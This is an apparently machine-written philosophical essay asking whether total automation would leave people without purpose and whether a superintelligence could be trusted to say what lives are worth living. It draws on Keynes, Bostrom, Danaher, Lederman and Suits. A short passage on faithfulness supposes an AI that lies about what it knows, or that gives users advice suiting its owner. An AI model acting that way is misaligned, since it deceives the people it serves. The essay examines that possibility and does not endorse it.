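# Human purpose after total automation, and whether a superintelligence could be relied on to tell people what to do with their time

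## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Total automation is a hypothetical condition in which machines do every task at least as well as any human and at lower cost. People who can no longer sell their labour would need some other claim on what the machines produce. Even if everyone were rich, there would still be the question of what people should do with their lives when nobody needs anything they do. One answer is to ask the machines, since an AI system that knows far more than any person about almost everything might also know how a particular person could best spend her time.

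### One day under total automation

We can imagine a woman of fifty who used to teach chemistry. Her school cut her job when machine tutors began to take every pupil further than she could. She now lives comfortably on a public income, and her days are free. The boy next door no longer wants her help with his homework, because his machine tutor identifies exactly where he goes wrong and never gets impatient. The swimmers she coached on Saturdays improve faster with a machine coach. She can cook dinner, and her family will eat it to be kind, though an automated kitchen would have produced a better one. In the evening a friend rings her in distress, but a machine would have found the right words sooner.

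The friend may want her rather than the right words. That is a serious objection, but she did most things because somebody needed them done, and the objection does not restore that reason.

As of October 2026, her day is still a thought experiment, because no system comes close to doing every task. AI has begun to displace people in some entry-level jobs, and Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, calls this stage a transitional era.

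In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is a world that has no need of human paid work. The teacher without a post is an example. She still has things to do for herself, because if she wants a strong heart she has to swim, and even a better coach cannot swim for her. Deep redundancy is a world that has no need of human effort for anything, including one's own health, learning and pleasure. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, gives Bostrom's example of nanobots, microscopic machines that condition the body during sleep and would make even the swimming optional. According to Hammerton, Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a fairly superficial problem compared with deep redundancy, and spends most of the book on the latter.

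The teacher's day falls between shallow and deep redundancy. Machines outdo her in everything she does for other people, but she still has to work for her own fitness and knowledge. The distinction matters for what advice could do for her, because she would still have some practical ends under shallow redundancy but none under deep redundancy.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Some definitions also include general wisdom. This report leaves wisdom out, because including it would settle by definition whether such a system knows how people should live. Superintelligence could also exist without total automation. A system could surpass every scientist and still be unable to fix a toilet because it has no hands, and people might keep hiring human plumbers even if a robot did the job slightly better.

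The singularity is the supposed point at which AI progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict life afterwards from life before. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who put the idea forward in 1993, called it "an opaque wall across the future" (quoted in Chapman 2026, *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*). In a 2005 passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil emphasised the speed and irreversibility of the change, and expected it to affect even the concepts people use to give their lives meaning. If nothing after the singularity can be predicted, there is little point in asking what the teacher should do then. Chapman, who writes about meaning, sensibly replies that the world may become incomprehensible, but people who survive and remain human will not be so very different. That reply depends on people remaining human, whereas Bostrom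 supposes that human nature itself becomes fully malleable, so that even the person asking the question could change.

### From Keynes to *Deep Utopia*

Worry about idle abundance predates the electronic computer. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during the Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) told his readers to look past the slump. He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in the progressive countries would be four to eight times as high. He based this on compound growth: capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies about sevenfold in a century, and he estimated that technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1 per cent a year. He expected technological unemployment, a term he thought some readers might not yet have heard, to be a passing maladjustment. If there were no important wars and no large rise in population,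 he thought the economic problem would be solved or nearly so.

Keynes expected the end of the struggle for subsistence to cause something like a general nervous breakdown, because that struggle had shaped human instincts and its end would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". As evidence, he pointed to rich people with an independent income and no duties or ties. He thought they were already living as everyone else eventually would, and that most of them had failed disastrously at living well. For the transition, he proposed spreading the remaining work thinly, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. After that, he expected people to honour those who could teach them "how to pluck the hour and the day virtuously and well". Keynes therefore already had the idea of turning to experts on how to live, although his experts were delightful human beings who led by example.

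The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted has not arrived, and nearly a century later Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* judged his prediction far off the mark. Keynes himself distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by getting ahead of their neighbours. He allowed that relative needs may be insatiable, which may be part of why the prediction failed. The failure is a reason to distrust forecast dates, but it does little to undermine the claim that people would struggle for a purpose if they no longer needed to work.

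Total automation is also harsher than anything Keynes described. The grandchildren he imagined still do three hours of real work a day. They can also work to meet other people's needs, which he says will remain reasonable after they no longer need to work for their own. The chemistry teacher has neither option. She would know that a machine could do better at any duty she took on to satisfy her instincts.

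Bostrom came to this harsher case after writing *Superintelligence* (2014), which was about AI development going wrong. *Deep Utopia* supposes that it goes right and asks what people would then live for. His answer is mostly hopeful, though it leaves open whether such lives would lack some kind of meaning. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has since taken up the subject in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, which contrasts optimists about a world without work with pessimists who fear the end of a key source of meaning. He recalls growing up thinking that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well, though he already sensed that geographical discovery was over and that Amundsen and Scott had been the last of their kind. Scripter describes a common reply to the pessimists, that people can find the goods of work in other, often better, activities. This reply works better for shallow redundancy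 than for deep redundancy.

### "Ask the superintelligence"

The proposal to let a superintelligence tell people what to do with their time is more often made in passing than worked out in detail. The blogger Scott Alexander came close to it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in a conversation about how governments might share out the wealth that AI produces. He feared that they would protect pointless jobs instead of paying everyone an income. But he found this hard to imagine, because people could ask a superintelligent AI where the policy leads and how it affects human flourishing, and it might reply that the policy is terrible and that they should do something else.

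Patel pointed out that a president can already ask a good economist whether tariffs are wise and get a pretty good answer. Alexander replied that the president would not trust the economist, whereas a system that is never wrong might end such disputes. But he could also imagine people getting conspiratorial about the system and the whole thing failing. He was talking about policy, not how one person should spend the day, but both his argument and his doubts about it extend readily to the teacher.

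His co-author on the scenario *AI 2027*, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, answered differently. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025) asked him what he would tell his children their adult life was for, in a world where AI has gone well and human work no longer matters much. Kokotajlo called it a tough question and offered some thoughts off the top of his head. He said people would do things rather like video games, for fun, and it would still matter that his children were good people with wisdom and virtue, because those are good in themselves. He said he did not know the purpose of humanity, and asked Douthat what it was now.

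Douthat suggested exploring space. Kokotajlo supported the idea but said that AIs would do the exploring, on human instructions, because people would only mess up the planning if they tried to help. In that picture, humans supply the aims and machines carry them out. If people ask the superintelligence what to aim at, the machines supply the aims too, and it is hard to say what part is left for humans.

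An essay at Wisdom of Crowds, a platform for writing on politics and culture, responded to this exchange by arguing that it may be a fatal mistake to secure survival first and leave the purpose of life until utopia arrives, however natural that order seems. The essay's reason is that people's idea of purpose shapes the technology they build. If people had spent the past century working in pursuit of beauty, for example, their tools might look quite different. The same objection applies to asking a superintelligence what people should do with their time, because that also postpones the question. Whoever trains the system will have had some view of what a good life is, or will have built one in without noticing.

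Chapman makes two arguments that count against the proposal, though neither addresses it directly. In his earlier book, *Better without AI*, he warns that AI systems nobody understands already make major social and cultural decisions for people, and that this may crush their ability to make sense of the world and so to act in it. If he is right, a person who consults the machine about everything may lose the capacity to judge its answers. In his later essay, Chapman holds that searching for meaning defeats itself, because meaning is present only in what one is already doing. On that view, the teacher's mistake is to search for meaning at all, whichever adviser she picks. Someone less sure than Chapman that the search is futile can still accept that "what should I live for?" may not be a question that more information can answer.

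### Four things a machine could offer

"Ask the AI what to do" covers several quite different requests, and much of the disagreement about it comes from running them together. The teacher could get any of these from a machine:

- Means to an end she has already chosen. She wants to swim 400 metres in under seven minutes, and the machine draws up a training plan.
- A forecast of what she will enjoy. The machine predicts that she would like choir singing more than pottery, and would give up pottery by March.
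- A judgement of what is worthwhile. The machine says that learning to sing well is a better use of her next ten years than swimming faster, whichever she would enjoy more.
- An instruction. The machine tells her to join the choir on Thursday, and she goes.

Delegating value choices means letting an AI decide what is worth pursuing, rather than just how to get what one already wants. Only the judgement and the instruction do this. The training plan serves a goal she has already chosen. The forecast tells her how much she would enjoy each option, but she still has to decide how much enjoyment should count, and she may reasonably take the pottery class because her sister is in it.

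In practice the kinds blend. Alexander's imagined conversation on Patel's podcast moves within a few sentences from a forecast (where does this lead?) to a judgement (terrible for human flourishing) and then to an instruction (do this other thing instead). A forecast also turns into a value choice by default if the teacher habitually does whatever scores highest for predicted enjoyment, because she is then living as if enjoyment were what mattered without ever having decided that it was.

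The kinds also differ in how well she can check them. Her time over 400 metres will show whether the plan worked, and by March she will know whether the system was right about the pottery. She has no comparable test of whether singing was the worthier pursuit. Being content after ten years would be some evidence, but she would be just as content if the system had gradually changed her wants to fit its advice.

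### Competence, faithfulness and standing

She could reasonably rely on the machine's view of what is worthwhile only under three conditions. One is competence, which means that the machine knows a correct answer. This presupposes that there is a correct answer and that it concerns her in particular. If several lives would be equally good for her, a competent machine would tell her so, and she would still have to choose among them.

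Faithfulness requires the machine to report the answer it has, and to do so in the teacher's interest. In his conversation with Douthat, Kokotajlo distinguished mistakes from lies. He thinks most of the false statements that people call hallucinations are mistakes, and he keeps the word "lie" for cases with evidence that the system knew better. Only lies are failures of faithfulness, since a mistake is a failure of competence. More intelligence should reduce mistakes, but it may only make lies harder to catch. Faithfulness also depends on whose interest the system serves. Kokotajlo expects that, by default, whoever owns the superintelligences will command them, and a machine that obeys its owner perfectly could still give the teacher advice that suits the owner.

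Standing requires that a life keep its value when the machine recommends it to someone. Suppose the best life for a person is one she works out for herself, through trial and some wasted years. Even if the machine correctly identifies this and honestly describes the life she would have arrived at, she does not get that life by following the description, because she has not worked it out herself. Relying on the machine then fails even though it meets the conditions of competence and faithfulness. Standing matters less for a training plan, though some people would rather work out even that on their own.

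When Alexander speaks of a system that is never wrong, he assumes its competence. The conspiratorial public he worries about doubts its faithfulness. Neither remark is about standing. In the same conversation with Patel, he also wondered whether people might enhance themselves until the answer was as obvious to them as to the AI. They would then have no need for deference, which means accepting a judgement because a trusted source gives it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. A related hope is that the machine could work from a person's idealised values, meaning what she would want if she were better informed, thought more clearly and had time to reflect.

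Nobody can observe a world after total automation, so all the evidence about it is indirect. Philosophical argument can show what follows if nobody needs anyone's effort, and whether one party can give another a purpose at all, but not how people would feel. Studies of people whose work nobody needs, the kind of evidence Keynes sought among the idle rich, show how they fare while most people around them still work. Reports from chess, Go and mathematics show what happens to a practice after machines overtake its best practitioners, though those practitioners can still be useful elsewhere. Experiments on AI advice can measure whether people follow it and benefit from it, mostly over short periods and on matters an experimenter can score. Records of real use show what people already ask machines to decide, and surveys show what people say they would want before they have tried it.

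## Whether total automation would leave people without purpose

The chemistry teacher did most things because somebody needed them done. We can turn her trouble into a general argument:

1. A meaningful life requires making a valuable difference.
2. People make a valuable difference only if things would go worse without their effort.
3. Under total automation, nothing would go worse without anyone's effort.
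4. Therefore, under total automation, nobody can live a meaningful life.

Meaning in life is the value a life has beyond being pleasant or morally right, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. A purpose is an aim that gives a person reason to act and organises part of her life. The argument is about meaning, but it also threatens purpose, because it is hard to organise a life around an aim when your efforts towards it make no difference. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

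In *The Real Threat of AI*, Kreuder (2022) imagines a future he calls Underwhelming Utopia. Machines can make any object, and robots notice when someone needs help and provide it at once. Science is complete. Anything new an artist might make already exists, because a creative AI made it first. Kreuder thinks this is in one way the world people are trying to build, but that it lacks a sense of purpose. He draws on Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users intensely pleasurable experiences they cannot tell from reality. Most people say they would not plug in, and many philosophers infer from this that friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people apart from the pleasure they bring. Kreuder counts a sense of purpose among these goods.

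Refusing to plug into the experience machine suggests that pleasure is not enough for a good life, but it does not show that a good life also requires being useful, which his argument needs. People in the machine meet only simulations and are wrong about almost everything that happens to them, while people in Underwhelming Utopia can have real friends and know a great deal.

### Danaher on severed effort

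The philosopher John Danaher makes a milder version of the argument in his book *Automation and Utopia*, quoted in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021). He argues that people can flourish and live meaningful lives only if their actions are significantly connected to how their own lives and their surroundings turn out, and that automating technologies undermine people's capacity for such lives by severing that connection. Danaher draws on Gwen Bradford's account of achievement as a difficult process that ends competently in a product. He counts outcomes as products, which makes finishing a marathon an achievement, but he doesn't count enjoying what a machine has produced as one.

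Tigard sees the same loss on a smaller scale when people rely on their phones for directions and birthday reminders. He proposes designing devices that respond when people demand reasons for what the devices do. This might make the teacher less bewildered by the machine that took over her pupils, but she would still have nothing to teach them.

Danaher had set out the problem in an earlier paper, *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017). As the philosopher Michael Hauskeller summarizes it in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life* (2017), Danaher expected machines to take over much of the pursuit of truth, since science increasingly depends on running algorithms over large datasets. He also expected them to solve some moral problems more reliably, such as how to distribute resources fairly. Games, hobbies and art might survive, because it was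 less clear that machines produced better results there. Art looked less safe by 2022, when Kreuder could get nine impressionist pictures of an avocado from an image generator in about 90 seconds. He worried that machines might come to outdo people at creative work too.

Danaher nevertheless welcomes the end of work, which *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) defines narrowly as activity performed for an economic reward. He does not deny that some people love their jobs, but he objects to the system in which they hold them. He argues that taking a job is usually rational for each person, but when everyone does it the result is bad for most workers: employers dominate them, their jobs are insecure, pay is very unequal, and work takes over their time and thoughts. Technology makes all of this worse, for example by making surveillance easier. He also thinks people could do better things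 with their time if they did not have to earn a living, provided they got a fair share of what the machines produced.

These two views are in tension, as Danaher admits. Machines capable of ending bad jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which are among the most meaningful things people do. He first hoped that people could keep up by merging with the technology, for instance through brain-computer interfaces. By 2019 he doubted this, because the technology might not arrive in time, and if it did, people with enhanced abilities might end up back at work. He now recommends withdrawing into a life mostly of games, with plenty of time for family and friends.

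His conclusion is also weaker than the numbered argument's. He thinks people would still get some meaning from what they did, though in an impoverished form. Knell and Rüther (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, agree with him that automation leaves a gap where achievement used to be, but they reject his game-based solution. They argue that a life without wage work would lose particular sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough.

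### Whether meaning requires making a difference

Two influential theories of meaning in life seem to support the first premise. Wolf (2010) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that "meaning in life arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about or with the attractive thing. The teacher's old job met all three conditions because she loved chemistry, chemistry is worth loving, and she could teach it to others. Under total automation, chemistry will be just as worthwhile and she may love it as much as ever, but it is unclear whether she can still do anything about it or with it.

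Wolf's phrase "with it" is broad. Someone who reads about chemistry in the evenings is doing something with it, whether or not anyone benefits. Stephen Macedo's introduction to Wolf's book describes the condition more strictly, as active, productive engagement. Wolf therefore supports the redundancy argument only if "productive" means producing something that would otherwise be missing.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's account of meaning lends more support to the view that total automation would leave people without purpose. Metz (2014), in *Fundamental conditions of human existence as the ground of life's meaning*, gives generosity, enquiry and creativity as examples of what can make a life noticeably meaningful. He argues that in all three, a person positively orients her rational nature towards fundamental conditions of human existence, which are those responsible for much else about human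 life. Someone does this by working out how diseases spread, but not by memorising bus timetables. According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that life in deep utopia would fail Metz's test, because the orientation has to produce value in the world and redundant people could no longer produce any.

That concession may be too quick. The critical review *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life* lists, among the things the theory has to accommodate, the idea that a person gains meaning especially by bringing about virtue or excellence in herself rather than promoting it in others. If the teacher finally masters quantum mechanics or becomes more patient, she has produced something valuable even though nobody else needed it. But deep redundancy would threaten this source of meaning too. Bostrom discusses brain editing that would put knowledge and skills into people's heads without study.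 The teacher would then have the excellence without having brought it about.

Bostrom's main reply to Metz is that people can orient themselves towards the good just by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around them. Deep utopia would offer better opportunities for this than the present world does, so he asks why this should not be enough. He develops the idea into a theory he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". The label suggests a purpose that takes in most of a person's life and has its source beyond it. On this theory, a person can live a meaningful life by loving and appreciating the good, without actively producing it. Hammerton finds the theory's elements familiar from other theories but their combination somewhat original.

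Hauskeller reached a similar view in his reply to Danaher. He says a wonderful book can make its readers' lives more meaningful as well as its writer's. People find meaning in walking through landscapes they did not design, so they could presumably find it in what machines achieve. He adds that if meaning depended on solving humanity's most pressing problems, few people would have meaningful lives even now.

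The last point works only against a very demanding version of the first premise. A defender can say that small differences are enough, such as helping the boy next door with his homework, and that total automation removes those too. The point about appreciation is harder to answer, because most people would agree that someone who has spent decades listening closely to Bach has gained something that matters beyond pleasure, even though her listening has not improved the music.

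But appreciation answers the worry about meaning better than the worry about purpose. The teacher wants to know what to do on Thursday, and "love what is good" does not settle it. Learning to appreciate something can be an aim, since it may take years to learn to follow a fugue. That aim survives shallow redundancy, but under deep redundancy a machine could give her the ability overnight by editing her mind, so she would not have to work for it.

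### Whether a difference requires being needed

Suppose two lifeguards see a child struggling in the water. One reaches him first and pulls him out, and the other would have done so a second later. The outcome would have been no worse if the first lifeguard had stayed on the beach. But she still saved him, and it would be odd to tell her that she had made no valuable difference. So the second premise is false as stated, because a person can be the one who does some good even when somebody else would otherwise have done it.

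Danaher's version avoids this objection because it requires only a significant connection between what people do and what happens. The first lifeguard has that connection. So does the teacher when she cooks dinner and her family eats it, even though the automated kitchen is available.

We can repair the redundancy argument, though, by basing it on people's reasons for acting. The good a task does for others gives a person little reason to do it if she knows that something else will reliably do it better and at no extra cost. The lifeguard ran because she could not be sure that anyone else would get there in time. If she knew that a faster and safer machine was already in the water, jumping in would only get in the way, and she would be doing it for her own sake. Total automation would put everyone permanently in that position. The repaired argument explains the teacher's loss of purpose,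 even if it does not show that everything she does is worthless.

The existence of more talented people does not already leave everyone without purpose, because those people are often unavailable. A swimming teacher's Saturday group needs her even though there are better coaches, because they are busy, expensive or live in another city. A machine coach would be available to every swimmer at once.

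### What only a particular person can provide

Under shallow redundancy, some things would still go worse without people's effort. The teacher's own fitness and knowledge, for instance, still depend on her. Other benefits depend on who provides them, as when the teacher's distressed friend may want to talk to her in particular. Danaher relies on benefits of this second kind when he makes family and friendship a large part of life after work.

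Parenting is a hard case because it combines both kinds of benefit. Lederman reports Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might give up raising their own children. A machine could be better than a father at teaching his child to read, and it would be unfailingly patient and caring. If the father would snap at the child and the machine would not, it would be selfish of him to get in the way.

Lederman is unsure whether Bostrom is right. He replies that at least some care meets small needs, unlike the work of curing a mortal disease, and that the value people get from helping one another might outweigh their doing it worse. This is a fair reply, but it matters who gets the value. If it goes to the father, who would otherwise feel useless, then the child is putting up with worse care to give his father a purpose. Parents do not have to maximise their children's welfare at every moment, so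 slightly worse care may be acceptable. Much worse care would not be, for example if a father treated his son's pneumonia himself because he wanted to feel needed.

Bostrom's argument has a gap if the child is the one who benefits. A boy may want his own father to put him to bed, even when his father is tired and irritable, and in that case a more patient machine would not give him what he wants. Who reads a bedtime story is a large part of the point. It matters much less who teaches a child to read, so a father could reasonably leave the lessons to a machine and keep reading the stories himself.

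However, this exception depends on what children continue to want. A child who has had a perfectly patient machine from birth may prefer it to his father at bedtime. Philosophical argument cannot show whether that would happen. If it did, the father would lose a role that never depended on his salary or skill.

### The optimists and Lederman's grief

People who run AI companies tend to expect that people will find purpose on their own. Lederman quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be "meaningless without hunting" and that a well-fed technological society had no purpose. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly says that today's jobs would look "fake" to a subsistence farmer. He thinks the jobs of the future may look fake to us, but he has "no doubt they will feel incredibly important and satisfying" to those who do them.

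The historical comparison is a good reason to distrust anyone who cannot imagine being happy without their current work, but it is weaker evidence about total automation. When hunting declined, people took up farming and other work that somebody needed, so their efforts never became completely redundant. Altman also assumes that there will still be jobs. He predicts how those jobs will feel, which would not satisfy anyone who accepts Wolf's condition that the object of a person's devotion must be worthy of it.

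Lederman dreads total automation at first, but ends up closer to the optimists than one might expect. He considers, one by one, the things he fears losing.

The first is discovery. Something can be discovered first only once, so if machines reach every new idea before people do, no human can devote a life to discovery. He used to think this might be an irreparable loss. He now thinks that being first has little value in itself, and that the joy of finding something out, the understanding, and the problem it solves matter instead. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions, and we would not think any worse of his life if it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier.

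The example is convincing about priority, but Fleming was still useful because people on Earth were dying of infections and the alien did nothing for them. Under total automation, the machine would already have treated them. The example shows that if the end of discovery is a disaster, it is because discovery is a way of serving people.

Lederman defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and he thinks it is clearly good in itself. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the manager of a robot factory promises to free everyone from the degradation of labour, and his engineer answers that there was something good in service. Lederman agrees that the end of service would be a loss, but he thinks it would not be a loss on balance, because most work is bad. He cites Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who quit because he could not find a job that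 left him time for himself, then cycled to Tibet and back and took to reading philosophy. Luo's 2021 post "Lying Flat is Justice" went viral among overworked young Chinese. Lederman also finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of other people's disease and need because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

His two reasons are not equally good. The fact that factory jobs are bad counts against paid employment, but not against all service. The teacher's unpaid homework sessions with the boy next door were service too, and neither of them wanted to escape. It is fair to call people narcissistic if they would keep others ill so that doctors had something to do, but the teacher need not want anything like that. She can be glad that the boy has a better tutor and still not know what to do with her afternoons.

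Lederman worries most about losing the sense of being part of large human projects, such as the advancement of knowledge. He has that sense now, although he calls his own work a backwater, because he understands enough of what the leading figures are doing. He shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. This would be a loss even for someone who never contributed anything. A keen reader of popular astronomy feels included in astronomy without having discovered a star, but she would stop feeling included if nobody could explain the results to her. Bostrom's reply about appreciation does not resolve this worry, because it is hard to appreciate what one cannot follow.

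Lederman nevertheless concludes that other goods would more than make up for the loss of work. He lists love between family and friends, better works of art than any that exist, and travel to places like Olympus Mons on Mars. People could choose projects that nobody needs and seek understanding for its own sake, even if a machine already had it. And each person would have to form her own character, which he calls the one job no machine can take away.

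Lederman still grieves, and he compares his grief to what he saw in his in-laws' village in the Italian Alps. The local dialects have separate words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation, and for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up the mountain and no longer know the names. It is reasonable to mourn these dialects, but even the old people do not want to return to the time fifty years ago when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman expects to feel the same about his profession. It trained him to produce knowledge, and he would not know how to be proud of a life spent on family, art and games. In a reply to readers of the essay, he said he wanted to show that many people are hostile to such a utopia out of personal grief, not because they have good reason to believe the world would be worse.

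### Losses that other goods do not repair

Scripter agrees with Lederman about the grief, but thinks people who point to other sources of meaning underestimate what workers lose. He argues that even Danaher, who claims that life outside work could be better, leaves out the lives people have already built and the society in which they lose their jobs.

In present-day societies, work organises the week and shows other people that someone contributes, so a person who loses her job while others keep theirs may come to see herself as a failure. Scripter draws on Bernard Williams's idea of ground projects, the undertakings that give a person reason to go on living. These projects take years to form, and people cannot simply decide to transfer them to a new activity. If self-driving lorries suddenly replaced long-haul drivers, a man who thought of himself as a trucker could read a list of excellent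 hobbies and find none that suited him. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, in which a source of meaning exists but a particular person cannot use it.

He thinks AI might cause two sorts of loss together, which he calls a meaning whack and a meaning wipe. A meaning whack is the sudden loss of a source of meaning, and a meaning wipe is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. The trucker would suffer both, because he would lose his job quickly and have no other trucking firm to go to. A basic income would keep him fed but would not restore his sense of who he was.

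This is a strong argument about people who live through the change, and Scripter applies it only to them. He grants that the link between work and meaning depends on circumstances, and that people could lead meaningful lives in a world without work. But his paper exposes a weakness in Lederman's argument about compensation. Lederman mostly compares whole worlds, and the future one may well be better. However, the chemistry teacher is already fifty, and her grandchildren's flourishing without work does not compensate her unless she too can find something she cares about in the new world.

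Even for people who can use the new goods, it is unclear how much those goods are worth. Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure and experiences of "heartrending beauty" might make up for a deficit of meaning in deep utopia. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one kind of value against another, so we cannot tell whether the compensation is worth it. The same objection applies to Lederman, who says that love and art would more than compensate for the loss of work but does not explain how he weighed them. Hammerton adds that Bostrom shows that utopian lives are highly meaningful on one plausible theory, but does not systematically defend that theory against its rivals.

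People differ in how much weight they give to meaning. Hyman Rosen, who commented on Lederman's essay, had been retired for over four years and spent his time on films, video games, books and social media. He said he was happy and looked only for low-key entertainment, not meaning. Lederman could enjoy the same things and still feel that he had nothing to be proud of. A superintelligence might predict accurately how happy each of them would be in deep utopia. To tell either of them that giving up meaning for pleasure was worthwhile, it would also need to know how much pleasure makes up for a given loss of meaning, and there may be no single correct answer.

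## Games and other self-set projects as an answer

Danaher and Lederman both expect people to turn to games once nobody needs their work. They use the word broadly, to cover cards and football but also any other self-set project, meaning an aim that people pursue by choice, under limits they accept, though nobody needs the result. The chemistry teacher's aim of swimming 400 metres in under seven minutes is already such a project, since nothing depends on whether she succeeds. Both philosophers build on the Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people who lacked nothing would spend their time playing games.

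In Aesop's fable, an ant stores food all summer while a grasshopper plays and then starves in the winter. Suits takes the grasshopper's side, in a dialogue between the insect and its disciples. His Grasshopper thinks the only argument against living as he does is that, at present, anyone who doesn't work dies. Prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival, and they try to reduce these sacrifices to zero. *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (The Marginalian, 2026) quotes Suits's conclusion that the ideal of prudence, like that of preventive medicine, is "its own extinction".

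Suits then imagines that prudence has succeeded. In the philosopher Thomas Hurka's retelling in the New Statesman (2019), people snap their fingers to get a beautiful house or a complete scientific understanding of the universe. Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), imagines machines that read people's minds and build the house as soon as they think of it. Nobody has to do one thing in order to get another. Suits expects people to tire of travelling, talking and lying on beaches, because they would have nothing left to strive for. They would need an activity that involves striving but is worth doing for itself, and he thinks games meet that need. One of his Utopians goes back to building houses by hand because carpentry takes more skill than ordering a house by telepathy.

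Suits's argument shows what people would still have to work at, but it doesn't establish his conclusion that playing games is the supreme good. If friends were as easy to come by as houses, people would no longer have to strive for friendship, but it would be worth as much as before. His argument is still enough to address the teacher's problem, which is that she has nothing to work at.

### Climbing Everest when a helicopter is available

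Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". For example, a woman who chooses to climb Everest when a helicopter could fly her to the summit is taking on unnecessary obstacles.

- There is a goal that we can describe without mentioning any rules. Hers is to stand on top of Everest. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game.
- There are permitted means. She may use her legs, an axe, ropes and whatever else climbers allow.
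- There are rules that forbid easier means in favour of harder ones. She may not take the helicopter.
- The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. She turns down the helicopter because she wants to climb, and a passenger hasn't climbed anything. Suits calls this the lusory attitude.

The passenger reaches the prelusory goal as surely as the climber does, and sooner. But she has not climbed the mountain, because climbing it means getting there within the rules, though the climber can still be as efficient as those rules allow, for example by choosing the best route. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* describes a talk in which Suits made the same point about American football. In his example, an imaginary team finds that it can score at will by slaughtering its opponents before each match, but it is then no longer playing football.

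The fourth part is needed because people often use inefficient methods without playing a game. In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a mechanical harvester. He isn't playing a game, because he would use the machine if he could. A rich neighbour who left her harvester in the barn because she enjoyed the challenge would be playing one, though the two might look the same to a passer-by.

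Total automation would put every worker in the neighbour's position, so any job people still chose to do by hand could become a game. Lederman thinks "games" is misleading and prefers "artificial projects", because Amundsen's and Scott's journeys to the South Pole fit the definition as well as bridge does. He also notes that the Greeks still ran sprints at their Olympics long after they had domesticated the horse.

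Some self-set projects fall outside the definition. If the teacher joins a choir because she wants to sing, no machine can offer her an easier way, since a recording would not be her singing. The obstacle is part of what she wants. Learning to sing is different, because under deep redundancy a brain edit would be an easier route. She would have to refuse it and practise, just as the climber refuses the helicopter.

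Turning a job into a game is harder to justify when it leaves someone else worse off, as when a father gives worse care so that he feels needed. Likewise, a teacher can't decide on her own to make a game of helping the boy next door with his homework. Games could give people back most of the activities that machines had taken over, but not the experience of meeting someone else's need.

### Whether people could bear to know they were playing

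Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of how his Utopia might fail. Its inhabitants come to feel that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They delude themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, persuade others of this, and eventually pass laws against using the computers. Later, everyone thinks of carpentry and science as vital work, and games are once again what people do between serious tasks.

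Mitchell finds the passage ambiguous and reads it mainly as a comment on the present, in which work and play are less distinct than people suppose. The philosopher Deborah Vossen reads it as a problem about Utopia itself. According to Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), she thinks Suits leaves people with a choice between delusion and oblivion, and she offers the experience of being "in the zone" as a way out. That may help a climber while she is absorbed in a climb, but it is less clear how it would help her the next day, when she asks what the climb was for.

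The vision is a story, so it can't show that people would come to feel this way. Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, made much the same prediction without a story. He thought most people could not find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games, and that only a sheltered academic would suppose otherwise. Lederman answered that academics are often worse than other people at getting value from anything but their jobs. He added that rock climbing is part of who he is, though he isn't particularly good at it. Neither had any data, but the disagreement matters because a self-set project would be a poor answer if it helped only people who could forget that they had set it themselves.

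### Why unnecessary difficulty might be worth the effort

Hurka thinks difficult activities are good in themselves, so he rejects the assumption, made by the Utopians in the vision, that an activity nobody needs can't be worth much. He thinks difficulty is why we call building up a business an achievement but not tying a shoelace. A game's goal is usually trivial, so any value in playing must come from how the player reaches it. The rules of rock, paper, scissors forbid the easiest way to win, but it is not a very good game because it is never hard.

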